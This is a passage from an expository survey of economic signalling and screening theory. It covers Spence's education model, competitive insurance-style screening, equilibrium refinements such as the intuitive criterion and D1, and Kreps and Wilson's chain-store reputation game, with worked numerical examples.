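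In equilibrium, the types must accept different contracts, and competition pushes these towards the pair that separates them with the least education: a wage of 1 with no education, and a wage of 2 with 1 unit. Less able workers gain nothing from the presence of the able, since they earn what they would earn on their own. The able each lose 0.5 because the less able could imitate them. Rothschild and Stiglitz noticed the same one-sided loss in insurance, where everyone could be better off if high-risk customers admitted their risk.

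### When no set of contracts is stable

The least-cost pair leaves an able worker with 1.5. An employer could attract everybody by offering slightly more than 1.5 with no education. The average worker produces 2 − q₁, where q₁ is the share of less able workers, so this offer can make a profit if

2 − q₁ > 1.5, which means q₁ < 1/2.

If 40 per cent of workers are less able, the average worker produces 1.6. An employer who offers everyone 1.55 makes 0.05 per worker, and both types are better off than before. But a rival can then offer 1.7 for 0.2 units of education. An able worker would keep 1.6 from that offer and a less able one 1.5, so only the able move. The first employer now loses 0.55 on every remaining worker and has to withdraw. The less able then take the 1.7 offer, which leaves them with 1.5 instead of 1. The average worker hired at 1.7 now produces only 1.6, so that offer loses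 money too.

Whatever contracts are on offer in this market, some employer has a reason to change them, so there is no equilibrium. The model developed to solve the problem of too many equilibria in Spence's model often has none at all, and Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) still draw this contrast between the two.

Rothschild and Stiglitz admitted they had no simple intuitive explanation, but they offered a partial one. What a worker's choice of contract reveals depends on the other contracts available. The employer offering 1.7 for 0.2 units attracts only able workers as long as another employer offers the less able 1.55. It ignores that its own offer will drive that other contract out of the market.

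With general costs of a₁ per unit for less able workers and a₂ for able ones, the least-cost pair leaves able workers with 2 − a₂/a₁. Competition upsets this pair if q₁ is less than a₂/a₁. These are exactly the markets where able workers would prefer that nobody signalled, since they can gain from signalling only if q₁ is above that ratio. Riley concludes in his survey that an equilibrium requires costs to fall fast enough as ability rises, in addition to the single-crossing condition.

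Rothschild and Stiglitz first thought it made no difference whether a firm sold one contract or several, since no firm would keep a contract that lost money. They then found that a firm could upset an apparent equilibrium by using the profit on one contract to cover the loss on another. In Spence's numbers, an employer might pay the less able 1.1 to make them less tempted to imitate the able. If 60 per cent of workers are less able, this costs 0.15 per able worker, whose wage falls to 1.85. The education requirement can then fall to 0.75, which leaves the able with 1.475, less than the 1.5 they get without the subsidy. If only 40 per cent are less able, the same subsidy leaves the able with about 1.517, so they are better off.

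A subsidy therefore succeeds in Spence's example only where a single shared contract would also have succeeded. In insurance it can succeed more often. Each further cut in cover hurts a cautious customer more than the last, so low-risk customers gain a lot when a strict limit on cover is relaxed even slightly.

How much this instability matters depends on how large a change employers will try. With 40 per cent of workers less able, an employer can upset the least-cost pair only by cutting the requirement from 1 unit to below 0.2. Asking for 0.99 units at a wage of 1.996 would attract everyone and lose about 0.4 per worker. Employers who try only small changes will therefore never find the profitable offer. Rothschild and Stiglitz called an arrangement that survives small changes a *local equilibrium*. Spence's looser definition lets any threshold between 1 and 2 persist. They thought it was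 reasonable for education, because competing with new contracts is harder when lags are long, but less convincing for insurance and credit.

Equilibria also exist if employers may pick their offers at random. Picard (2009) notes that Rosenthal and Weiss constructed one for Spence's model in 1984, but that most later writers have not considered random offers a reasonable assumption.

### Wilson's and Riley's replies

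In the market where 40 per cent of workers are less able, each profitable offer is profitable only because rivals do not respond to it. Two replies to Rothschild and Stiglitz kept the menus of contracts but changed how rivals may respond to a new offer.

Charles Wilson's *A Model of Insurance Markets with Incomplete Information* (1977) allows employers to withdraw contracts that have started to lose money. A new contract breaks an equilibrium only if it stays profitable after these withdrawals. Suppose everyone earns 1.6 with no education and a newcomer offers 1.7 for 0.15 units of education. The able would move, since they would keep 1.625 after education costs, while the less able would at first stay. The old contract would then lose money and be withdrawn. The less able would follow the able to the newcomer, who would be paying 1.7 to workers producing 1.6 on average. A newcomer who foresees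 this does not make the offer, so everyone goes on earning 1.6 without education. If more than half of workers are less able, Wilson's definition gives the least-cost pair, as before.

Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, allowed rivals to add contracts instead. If employers offer the least-cost pair and a newcomer offers everyone 1.55 with no education, a rival can respond with 1.7 for 0.2 units and take the able workers. The newcomer then pays 1.55 to workers who produce 1, so its offer loses money. Riley called a set of contracts a *reactive equilibrium* if this kind of response makes every new offer unprofitable. He proved that the least-cost separating outcome is the only reactive equilibrium, however few workers are less able.

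The two definitions give different predictions for the same market. If 40 per cent of workers are less able, nobody studies under Wilson's definition and everyone earns 1.6. Under Riley's, the able keep 1.5 after the cost of education and the less able earn 1, so both types are worse off than under Wilson's.

Each prediction depends on a response that the other definition rules out. The rival who offers 1.7 for 0.2 units makes a profit only while the newcomer keeps offering 1.55 at a loss. If the newcomer withdrew that offer, less able workers would take the 1.7 offer and the rival would lose money too. Wilson's employers can withdraw contracts but not design new ones, which Rothschild and Stiglitz called "a peculiar halfway house". They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would consider how its rivals might respond.

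Riley was later sceptical of both approaches. In his 2001 survey he conjectured that his outcome and Wilson's would each be an equilibrium if firms could both add and withdraw contracts. He also wrote that a story about hypothetical adjustments is a poor substitute for a formal model of how a market changes over time. Spence had suggested in his early work that very fierce competition would probably produce a cycle.

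In *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2018), Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko continued the attempts to repair the insurance model. They found that an equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can choose what information to disclose.

### A continuous range of abilities

With two types, able workers have to deter only the less able from imitating them, but if ability varies continuously, each worker has to deter others who are almost as able. Suppose a worker of type t produces output t, and y units of education cost that worker y/t. The lowest type is t₀, and education again has no effect on output.

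Let w(y) be the wage for y units. A worker of type t chooses y to maximise w(y) − y/t. At the best choice, one more unit raises the wage by exactly what it costs:

w′(y) = 1/t.

If education reveals ability and employers make no profit, a worker of type t earns t. Replacing t with w(y) gives

w′(y) = 1/w(y).

Multiplying both sides by w(y) gives w(y)w′(y) = 1. The left side is the rate at which w²/2 changes with y, so w²/2 = y + C for some constant C.

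The lowest type determines C. Employers cannot think worse of a worker than that he is the lowest type, so he earns at least t₀ without education. In a separating equilibrium he cannot earn more, and he therefore buys none. This means that w(0) = t₀ and C = t₀²/2, so

w(y) = √(t₀² + 2y) and y(t) = (t² − t₀²)/2.

The wage rises more slowly as education increases, which confirms that each worker's choice is a maximum and not a minimum.

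For t = 2 and t₀ = 1, the worker acquires (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 units of education at a cost of 1.5/2 = 0.75. He earns 2 and keeps 1.25. In the two-type example, a worker with the same productivity and the same cost per unit needed only 1 unit and kept 1.5. The type-2 worker needs more here because his education must also deter workers of types between 1 and 2 from imitating him. A worker of type 1.9 keeps about 1.213 with the education for his own type and would keep about 1.211 if he acquired 1.5 units and passed as type 2, so the requirement only just deters him.

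This model has only one separating equilibrium, even if employers never compete with new offers. That equilibrium depends on the lowest type but not on how common each type is. The two-type example has many separating equilibria because the gap between 1 and 2 allows different thresholds. Pooling equilibria remain possible in both. In 1981, Spence solved a related model with the same form of education cost, but in which schooling raises output. His equation produced a family of wage schedules, and he chose the one with the least overinvestment in education.

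Screening models have more trouble with a continuous range of types. Riley proved in 1979 that the market then has no equilibrium if rivals do not respond to new offers. Separation fails at the bottom of the range. Suppose types are spread evenly from 1 upwards and an employer offers a wage of 1.02 with no education required. Everyone up to about type 1.22 would do better by accepting than by paying for education. These workers produce about 1.11 on average, so the offer is profitable. But a rival can undercut it because it gives different types the same contract.

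Riley explains in his survey that the result depends on every type wanting to work in the industry. Suppose instead that anyone can earn 1.5 elsewhere, so that only types above 1.5 work in the industry. An employer who offered 1.52 without education would attract everyone from type 1 to about type 1.77. These workers would produce about 1.38 on average, so the offer would lose money. An equilibrium can then exist if the cost of education also falls fast enough with ability.

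### The share of the gain lost to signalling

Theorists have long known that separation is wasteful, but they had no simple measure of how wasteful. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* proposes one for models with a continuous range of types. It defines a type's *waste ratio* as

cost of the equilibrium signal ÷ gain from being recognised as that type instead of as the lowest type.

For the worker of type 2 above, recognition raises the wage from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. Signalling costs 0.75, so the waste ratio is 75 per cent. For a worker of type t, the ratio in this example is (t + t₀)/(2t), where t₀ is the lowest type. It is close to 100 per cent for workers just above the lowest type and falls towards 50 per cent for the most able. If the lowest type produces nothing, so that t₀ = 0, it is 50 per cent for everyone.

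The paper gives a formula for cases in which the ratio is the same for all types. Let β be the percentage by which the gain rises when a worker's perceived type rises by 1 per cent. Let σ be the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the worker's true type rises by 1 per cent. If both are constant, the waste ratio is

β/(β + σ).

When t₀ = 0, productivity is t and cost is y/t, β and σ are both 1 and the formula gives one half. Separation takes more signalling when β is larger, because workers have more to gain from passing as slightly better than they are, and less when σ is larger, because better workers have a bigger cost advantage.

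When β and σ vary with type, the waste ratio is a weighted average of β/(β + σ) over all lower types, and the paper's bounds follow from this. If β is 2 and σ is known only to lie between 1 and 3, the waste is between 2/5 and 2/3 of the gain. For the type-2 worker with t₀ = 1, β is at least 2 for every type up to 2 and σ is 1, so at least 2/3 of the gain must be lost.

Making the signal harder for everyone does not change the waste ratio, provided that the cost is the signal's difficulty multiplied by a factor that depends on the worker's type. If each unit of education cost twice as much, the type-2 worker would acquire 0.75 units instead of 1.5 and still spend 0.75. Doubling the value of recognition would double the spending, so the share lost would stay the same. The paper applies this to the dispute over whether college admission tests should be easier or harder, and concludes that neither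 change would necessarily reduce the waste. A test that increased the advantage of able students could reduce it. Alex Frankel, who co-wrote the paper, told Chicago Booth Review, in *The Hidden Cost of Getting Noticed* (2026), that such a test would help reduce wasteful preparation. The argument assumes that students differ only in ability, and it may fail if some are just better at taking tests.

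Competition among workers has the opposite effect to competition among employers. Suppose N candidates compete for one job, which goes to the candidate who appears most able. If abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and σ is 1, the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N, so signalling wastes half the value of the job when there are two candidates and 99 per cent when there are a hundred. More jobs for the same number of candidates would reduce the waste.

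The waste ratio compares the separating equilibrium with an ideal in which employers learn each worker's type at no cost, so a high ratio does not show that workers would be better off without signalling. To compare separation with pooling, the paper adds employers who invest more in workers they believe to be more able, so that knowing a worker's type raises output. If β and σ are both 2, signalling uses up half the gain. Separation then produces more than pooling, net of signalling costs, if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its mean. If it is smaller, the signals cost more than the better investments add.

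## Which beliefs about unexpected signals are reasonable, 1982–1993

When workers choose their education before employers make offers, a requirement of 1.6 units can persist as long as workers expect employers to assume that anyone who acquires less has low productivity. In the 1980s, game theorists looked for rules, called *refinements*, to separate reasonable beliefs of this kind from unreasonable ones. A refinement restricts what the receiver may believe after a signal that no one sends in equilibrium, and it rules out every equilibrium that depends on a belief it doesn't allow.

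### How an untested belief deters workers

With a threshold of 1.6, an able worker keeps 1.2 after paying for education. He would gain by acquiring only 1.2 units if that earned him a wage above 1.8. Employers pay 1 plus the probability that the worker is able, so they would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that he is able. If he expects them to be less sure, he stays at 1.6.

In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (2008), Eső and Schummer describe an off-path belief as the sender's hypothesis about what the receiver would think after a deviation. The employers in this example never judge a worker with 1.2 units. The equilibrium requires only that workers expect to be judged harshly if they choose that amount, and the dispute is about when that expectation is reasonable.

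### What sequential equilibrium adds

Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) required players to act in their own interest, given their beliefs, even at points that play never reaches. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium shares this requirement, which rules out empty threats. Suppose 60 per cent of workers are less able, everyone acquires 1.3 units of education for a wage of 1.4, and employers threaten to pay nothing to anyone without it. A less able worker studies because the 0.1 he keeps after the cost of education is better than nothing. But the threat is not credible, because even a less able worker produces 1, so no belief could justify a wage of zero. Once the lowest possible wage is 1, employers can make everyone acquire at most 0.4 units.

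Kreps and Wilson also required beliefs to be *consistent*, a condition Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. If players choose every option with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines beliefs everywhere in the game. Consistent beliefs are the limits of beliefs calculated this way as the players' strategies approach the equilibrium.

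Cho and Sobel (1990) note in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* that this requirement does not restrict off-path beliefs in a signalling game. Suppose the two types are equally common and nobody studies, except that one less able worker in a thousand and one able worker in a million acquire 0.8 units by mistake. Almost everyone with 0.8 units is then less able, and swapping the two error rates would make almost all of them able. Either pattern can persist as mistakes become rarer, and other patterns give every other belief. Sequential equilibrium therefore allows every threshold from 1 to 2, as well as the pooling equilibria.

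### The intuitive criterion

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed that a receiver who sees an unexpected signal should consider which types of sender could have wanted to send it. They called this rule the *intuitive criterion* and illustrated it with a game in which the sender's choice of breakfast is the signal.

A man orders beer or quiche while a stranger watches. The man is "surly" with probability 0.9 and a "wimp" with probability 0.1. The stranger then decides whether to challenge him to a duel, and does so if he thinks the man is more likely to be a wimp. Surly men prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the man and avoiding the duel is worth 2, which gives him these payoffs:

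| Type and breakfast | No duel | Duel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Surly, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | 3 | 1 |

The types cannot separate. If only wimps ate quiche, the stranger would fight everyone who ordered it, and a wimp would switch to beer to get 2 instead of 1. There are two pooling equilibria. In one, both types drink beer and the stranger would fight anyone who ordered quiche. In the other, both types eat quiche and the stranger would fight anyone who ordered beer. The quiche equilibrium requires the stranger to think a beer drinker is probably a wimp, although wimps dislike beer.

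Cho and Kreps's test has two steps. Applied to the quiche equilibrium, it runs as follows:

1. Find out which types could possibly gain from ordering beer. A wimp already gets 3, and beer would give him at most 2, even if the stranger left him alone. A surly man gets 2 and could get 3. The stranger should therefore rule out the wimp.
2. Check whether any remaining type would gain once the stranger has ruled out the others. A stranger who is sure that the man is surly does not fight, so a surly man gets 3 by ordering beer. The quiche equilibrium fails.

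The equilibrium in which both types drink beer passes the test. A surly man gets 3 from beer and cannot gain by switching to quiche, so the stranger may take anyone who eats quiche for a wimp and fight him. A wimp therefore has no reason to switch, since he would get 1 instead of 2.

The general rule replaces breakfast with any off-path signal *m*. Let u\*(t) be what type t gets in the equilibrium. The first step keeps the types for which

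u\*(t) ≤ the most t could get from *m*,

where the receiver may respond in any way that some belief would justify. In the second step the receiver may hold any belief about the types that remain. The equilibrium fails if, for at least one of them,

the least t could get from *m* > u\*(t).

Theorists often explain the criterion by imagining that the sender makes a short speech. A surly man who orders beer could point out that a wimp would have had nothing to gain by ordering it. The speech doesn't change the payoffs, but the stranger can check its argument against them. This reasoning, known as *forward induction*, treats a deviation as a deliberate choice by someone who knows what he is giving up. A stranger who thought men sometimes order the wrong breakfast by accident would learn nothing from the argument.

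### The criterion in Spence's model

Suppose the threshold is again 1.6 units, but a worker has 1.2. Even at a wage of 2, a less able worker with that much education would be left with 0.8, less than the 1 he gets without education. An able worker would keep 1.4, more than the 1.2 he keeps by meeting the threshold. Employers should therefore conclude that the worker is able and pay him 2. Able workers would then choose 1.2 units instead of 1.6, so the equilibrium fails.

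The same argument removes every threshold above 1, since an able worker can always deviate to a level between 1 and the threshold. It does not remove the threshold of 1 itself. A less able worker with 0.9 units of education could keep 1.1 if employers took him for able, so employers cannot rule out that a worker who chooses 0.9 units is less able. They may then pay such a worker 1, in which case nobody deviates.

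Pooling also fails. If the types are equally common and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5. After the cost of acquiring 0.8 units of education, a less able worker would keep at most 1.2, while an able one could keep 1.6. Only an able worker could gain from this choice, so employers should again infer that whoever makes it is able. In general, an able worker can gain by leaving any pool if they acquire between q₁ and 2q₁ more units than everyone else, where q₁ is the share of less able workers.

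The criterion also removes the semi-separating equilibrium in which two-thirds of the less able acquire 0.5 units. In that equilibrium, able workers keep 1.25 and less able workers keep 1, so a deviation to 1.2 units could benefit only the able. Only the least-cost separating outcome is left, whatever the share of less able workers. Riley reached this outcome by letting employers experiment with wages, whereas here they only interpret what a worker has done.

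### Divinity and D1, for three or more types

When there are two types, ruling out one of them identifies the other. When there are more, employers may be unable to rule out enough of them. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* works through a market in which three types produce 1, 2 and 3 and pay 1, 1/2 and 1/3 per unit of education. They make up 35, 20 and 45 per cent of workers. Four of the equilibria leave them with the following amounts after the cost of education:

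| Education of types 1, 2 and 3 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0 and 3.27 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0, 1.69 and 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

(The paper gives 1.1 units in the last row, but the payoffs it reports require 1.69.)

In the equilibrium in the top row, types 1 and 2 both go without education and earn their average output, 1.36. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, although a type-2 worker would prefer to acquire 1 unit if he could earn 2, which would leave him with 1.5 after the cost of education. Employers cannot rule out type 1 at 1 unit, because a type-1 worker would keep 2 if they mistook him for type 3, so they can pay as little as 1. Between 1.64 and 3.27 units, they can rule out type 1 but not type 2, so they can pay as little as 2, which is not enough to attract anyone.

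Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, proposed comparing how willing the types are to deviate. In this equilibrium, a type-1 worker would need a wage of at least 2.36 to acquire 1 unit of education, a type-3 worker 2.24 and a type-2 worker 1.86. Any wage that would tempt type 1 or type 3 would therefore more than satisfy type 2. Their *divine equilibrium* requires, roughly, that an unexpected signal not make the receiver think a less willing type more likely relative to a more willing one.

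A stricter version, which Cho and Kreps labelled D1, gives the less willing type zero probability. The receiver must rule out type s if another type t would strictly gain from every response that leaves s at least as well off as in equilibrium. In the example, employers who see 1 unit of education must conclude that the worker is type 2 and pay 2. The type-2 worker then deviates, so the equilibrium fails.

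Of the four equilibria in the table, only the fully separating one, with 0, 1 and 3 units, survives D1. Whenever types share a level of education, the highest type among them needs the smallest raise to acquire slightly more. If nobody studies and everyone earns 2.1, a type-3 worker would acquire 0.01 units for a raise of about 0.003, while a type-1 worker would need 0.01. Under D1, this small difference is enough to require employers to be certain that anyone with 0.01 units is type 3, and so to pay 3. Type-1 workers would also gain from acquiring 0.01 units at that wage, but D1 still rules them out. The intuitive criterion does not, and it eliminates this pooling equilibrium only by considering a deviation to more than 1.8 units, which types 1 and 2 would not want even for a wage of 3.

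Cho and Sobel showed that D1 leaves a single outcome when all types want the same things from the receiver, the receiver responds better to higher types, the single-crossing condition holds, and signals and responses vary continuously. In games with finitely many signals and responses where all types rank the responses alike, they found that D1 almost always agrees with *strategic stability*, a more abstract requirement from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens that a set of equilibria survive every kind of small mistake by the players.

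If education has an upper limit, the outcome that survives D1 may not separate the types. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers are less able, as in Spence's two-type market, and no school offers more than 0.3 units. Everyone then acquires 0.3 units and earns 1.4. This pool would fail if more education were available, because able workers could acquire more than 0.3. At the limit they can only acquire less, and under D1 employers attribute that choice to the less able, who save more by cutting back. If the limit is 0.7, two-sevenths of the less able acquire 0.7 units along with all the able. If the limit is 1 unit or more, the types separate.

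Several outcomes can survive D1 when education is available only in fixed amounts. In an example from Cho and Sobel, half the workers produce 2/3 and the other half produce 1. The only course available costs the less able 1/2 and the able 1/4. If nobody takes it, everyone earns 5/6. An able worker who took it would have at most 3/4 after paying for it, so he has no reason to do so. In another equilibrium, all the able workers take the course and are left with 3/4, while the less able skip it and earn 2/3. Both types would prefer the first equilibrium, but D1 cannot remove the second, because it restricts only beliefs about signals that nobody sends, and here some workers take the course and others do not.

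D1 depends on a fine comparison of how willing each type is to deviate. Eső and Schummer later defended the outcome D1 selects without using that comparison. They looked for deviations that employers could attribute to only one set of types, because every type in the set would gain and no other type would, whichever members of the set employers thought had deviated. In the three-type example, 1 unit of education at a wage of 2 attracts only type 2 away from the top-row equilibrium. Eső and Schummer found that in games like Spence's, only the least-cost separating outcome is immune to such deviations.

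Another weakness is that D1 compares a deviation only with what each type gets in equilibrium. A type that would gain from the deviation might gain even more from a different one, and so be unlikely to choose the first. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) gives a weaker rule that allows for this and also lets different senders expect different reactions to the same deviation.

### Stiglitz's objection

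Suppose only 10 per cent of workers are less able. If nobody studies, everyone earns 1.9. The intuitive criterion rules out this outcome because only able workers could gain by acquiring, say, 0.15 units of education. A less able worker who did so would keep at most 1.85, while an able one could keep 1.925. Employers must therefore believe that a worker with 0.15 units is able, which gives able workers a reason to study. In the outcome that survives, able workers keep 1.5 and less able ones earn 1, so both types are worse off than when nobody studies.

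Able workers do no better as less able workers become rarer, although they would earn 2 without studying if there were no less able workers. Cho and Sobel acknowledged that adding an improbable type could change the equilibrium dramatically. If one worker in a million produced only 0.5 and paid 2 per unit of education, type-1 workers would need 0.25 units to distinguish themselves from that worker. Type-2 workers would then need 1.25 units instead of 1 and keep 1.375 instead of 1.5.

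The problem extends beyond education. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, calls the intuitive criterion "mild and standard" and applies it to borrowers who may default. A borrower with more assets to lose is more likely to repay, but only the borrower knows their value. Suppose several kinds of borrower offer the same interest rate, and those with few assets default. A smaller loan at a slightly lower rate would appeal only to borrowers who meant to repay, since defaulters never pay the interest and would lose from borrowing less. Lenders should therefore trust anyone who offers the lower rate, and the original arrangement collapses. Li proves that every borrower ends up with the payoff of someone known to have the fewest assets, which is the worst equilibrium payoff for all of them.

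An outcome can be bad for everyone and still be what happens, so low payoffs do not refute the criterion. Joseph Stiglitz's objection, which Cho and Kreps reported in their own paper, is that the reasoning behind it contradicts itself. *Persuasive Selection* sets the argument out for Spence's model. With 10 per cent of workers less able, it goes like this:

- Employers credit 0.15 units to able workers and pay 2 for it, so all the able acquire 0.15 units.
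- Only the less able now have no education, so employers should pay uneducated workers 1 instead of 1.9.
- A less able worker would then rather acquire 0.15 units too, since he would keep 1.85 if employers went on paying 2 for it.
- Workers with 0.15 units are now a random draw, and employers should pay them 1.9.
- An able worker would keep 1.825 at that wage, less than the 1.9 he had in the pool, so he has no reason to deviate.

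The criterion stops after the first step. It changes what employers believe about a worker with 0.15 units of education, but assumes they still pay 1.9 to workers with none. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, made this assumption explicit by studying a game in which the sender chooses between an unexpected signal and a sure payment equal to the sender's equilibrium payoff. The sure payment stays the same however many types turn it down.

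Holding the payment fixed makes sense if deviations are rare. One worker with 0.15 units of education gives employers no reason to cut the wage of everyone without any. But the argument that persuades one able worker to deviate applies to every able worker, so employers who find it convincing should expect them all to deviate. Cho and Kreps were aware of such difficulties and wrote that their criterion was "not completely intuitive". In a 2023 textbook, Kreps let readers judge which of these restrictions appealed to them.

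### Comparing whole equilibria

If Stiglitz is right, a belief about one signal cannot change without changing beliefs about the others. One response is to require employers to assume that a deviation comes from exactly the types that would gain from it, in their usual proportions. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed a rule of this kind in 1986. When 10 per cent of workers are less able, however, no equilibrium satisfies it. The pool still fails because only able workers would acquire 0.15 units of the signal for a wage of 2. The separating outcome also fails, because both types would prefer to acquire 0.01 units for a wage of 1.9. Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance had the same problem, since some insurer could profit by changing any given arrangement.

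Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argued that some earlier refinements had problematic logical foundations. In their alternative, a deviation makes sense only as part of another complete equilibrium. Roughly, one equilibrium *defeats* another if it uses a signal that nobody sends in the other, every type that sends the signal does at least as well as in the other equilibrium, and at least one of those types does better. An equilibrium is *undefeated* if no other equilibrium defeats it.

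When 10 per cent of workers are less able, a pool in which everyone acquires 0.01 units of education defeats the separating outcome. Nobody acquires 0.01 units in the separating outcome, and both types would earn about 1.89 in the pool after the cost of education. The pool in which nobody studies defeats that one, because both types save the cost of 0.01 units, and no other equilibrium defeats it. An able worker who acquired 0.15 units could not expect a wage of 2, because there is no equilibrium in which only able workers acquire so little.

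If 60 per cent of workers are less able, the result reverses. Able workers keep 1.5 by separating and 1.4 if nobody studies, so the separating outcome defeats the pooling one. The result switches when half of the workers are less able. This is also the point at which an employer in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model can upset the separating contracts with a single offer to everyone.

The choice of refinement affects whether economists judge signalling to be wasteful. Perri (2011), in *Spence Revisited*, applied undefeated equilibrium to a version of Spence's model with two kinds of job. Suppose able workers produce 2 and less able workers 1 in a skilled job, while everyone produces 1.2 in an unskilled one. Able workers can then separate by acquiring 0.8 units of education at a cost of 0.4, which leaves them with 1.6. If fewer than a third of workers are able, signalling raises total income,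 because the gain from putting people in the right jobs exceeds the cost of education. If the able share is between a third and 60 per cent, they still signal, but total income falls. Above 60 per cent nobody signals, because able workers would earn more than 1.6 if they were pooled with the less able. Under the intuitive criterion, able workers would signal in all three cases. Perri concluded that when the gains from job allocation are not trivial, wasteful signalling does not seem to be the most likely result.

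More than one equilibrium is often undefeated. The three-type example has a pool in which everyone earns 2.1 and an equilibrium in which types 2 and 3 both acquire 1.69 units. Neither defeats the other, because type 2 prefers the pool and type 3 prefers the other equilibrium. Both equilibria of the breakfast game are also undefeated, because surly men prefer the beer equilibrium and wimps prefer the quiche one.

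*Persuasive Selection* tries to settle such conflicts by asking what the reluctant type would do once the others had moved. If type-3 workers leave the pool for 1.69 units of education, employers should expect only types 1 and 2 among the uneducated and pay them 1.36. A type-2 worker would then rather follow type 3 and keep 1.85. The paper calls the equilibrium with 1.69 units more *persuasive* than the pool because employers can explain why every type that uses this signal would end up using it. The same argument selects the equilibrium in which both types order beer for breakfast. Once surly men switch to beer, the stranger fights anyone who orders quiche, so the wimp switches too.

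In Spence's model and others like it, the paper proves that this rule always selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. With two types, the workers separate if more than half of them are less able, and otherwise none of them gets any education. Wilson's screening model gives the same result, so the prediction no longer depends on which side moves first.

The rule can also choose between equilibria when workers already use every signal. In Cho and Sobel's example with a single course, the rule selects the equilibrium in which nobody takes the course. Both types of worker prefer this equilibrium, so employers should treat an applicant without the course as a random draw from the population. Employers can reach this conclusion without seeing anything unexpected, but they have to work out which equilibrium each type would prefer and trust that workers have reasoned the same way.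 Finding out whether people or learning algorithms reason like this requires experiments.

*Persuasive Selection* describes a game with two equally likely types and two signals, one of which can earn the sender 1 and the other only 0.1. Both types want the receiver to identify them correctly. In one equilibrium type 1 sends the better signal and type 2 the worse one, and in another they swap. Each equilibrium is more persuasive than the other, because whichever type sends the better signal prefers that equilibrium. A receiver who sees the better signal therefore cannot tell which type sent it. The paper suggests that both types may then settle for the worse signal, although this equilibrium is the least persuasive by the paper's own measure.

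## Proving and hiding a type outside the labour market, 1975–2002

In Spence's model, able workers reveal their type through costly schooling. Other senders would rather hide their type, and some can prove it at no cost. Economists and biologists studied such cases from the mid-1970s, and their results help show which parts of Spence's argument depend on schooling being costly.

### A weak firm that fights like a tough one

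In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) analysed a chain store with a monopoly in several towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to enter, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. An ordinary, or "weak", chain loses 1 in a price war, gets 0 from sharing, and gains *a*, more than 1, if the rival stays out. A rival that stays out gets 0. A rival that enters gains *b* if the chain shares and loses 1 − *b* if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1.

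The chain would like a reputation for fighting, but the economist Reinhard Selten had shown that it cannot build one if everybody knows it is weak. In the last town it has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the second-last town would therefore not change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town.

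Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting rivals to sharing the market with them. Rivals do not know which type they face, so a weak chain can hide its type by fighting.

Suppose there are two towns, 20 per cent of chains are tough, and *b* is 0.5. In the last town, a tough chain will fight and a weak one will share. The rival there enters if it thinks the chain is probably weak, stays out if it thinks the chain is probably tough, and is indifferent if it puts the probability of toughness at exactly 0.5. In the first town, a weak chain cannot always share or always fight:

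- If weak chains always shared, a war would prove that a chain was tough and keep the second rival out. A weak chain would then gain *a* − 1 by fighting.
- If weak chains always fought, a war would reveal nothing. The second rival would still put the probability of toughness at 0.2 and would enter, so the war would have been a waste.

A weak chain therefore has to randomise. If it fights with probability *x*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a chain that has fought is tough. This must equal 0.5, the point at which the second rival is indifferent:

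0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*x*) = 0.5, which means *x* = 0.25.

In the semi-separating equilibrium, out of 100 chains, all 20 tough ones fight and so do 20 of the 80 weak ones, so half of those that fight are tough. The second rival then stays out with probability 1/*a*. A weak chain loses 1 by fighting and expects to gain (1/*a*) × *a* = 1 afterwards, so it is also indifferent.

A reputation is worth more when more towns lie ahead. Let *n* be the number of towns left, including the present one, and *p* the probability that rivals give to toughness. If *p* is less than *b*ⁿ⁻¹, a weak chain fights with probability

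(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹),

and otherwise it always fights. With the same numbers, a weak chain would fight three-quarters of the time with three towns left, and always with four or more.

A rival stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ, so in this example nobody enters until two towns are left. Even if only one chain in a thousand is tough, no rival enters while ten or more towns remain. During that time a weak chain benefits from its reputation without ever having to fight a rival.

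As in Spence's model, the signal costs one type more than the other. But a chain has only two possible responses to entry, so a tough chain cannot fight harder to stop weak chains from imitating it. Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that this made imitation easy, and that a continuous range of actions can allow the types to separate.

Kreps and Wilson's model also has an equilibrium that depends on an odd off-path belief. If there are two towns and two-thirds of chains are tough, both types may share the market with the first rival because the second rival would take fighting as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson excluded this equilibrium by requiring that fighting never make a chain look weaker.

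The result can hold even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article, analyses this case formally. This weaker requirement makes the result more realistic, but also easier to manipulate. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome from a long game by choosing the right small doubt at the start, and they pointed out that game theory does not help in choosing it.

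### Why sellers reveal bad news

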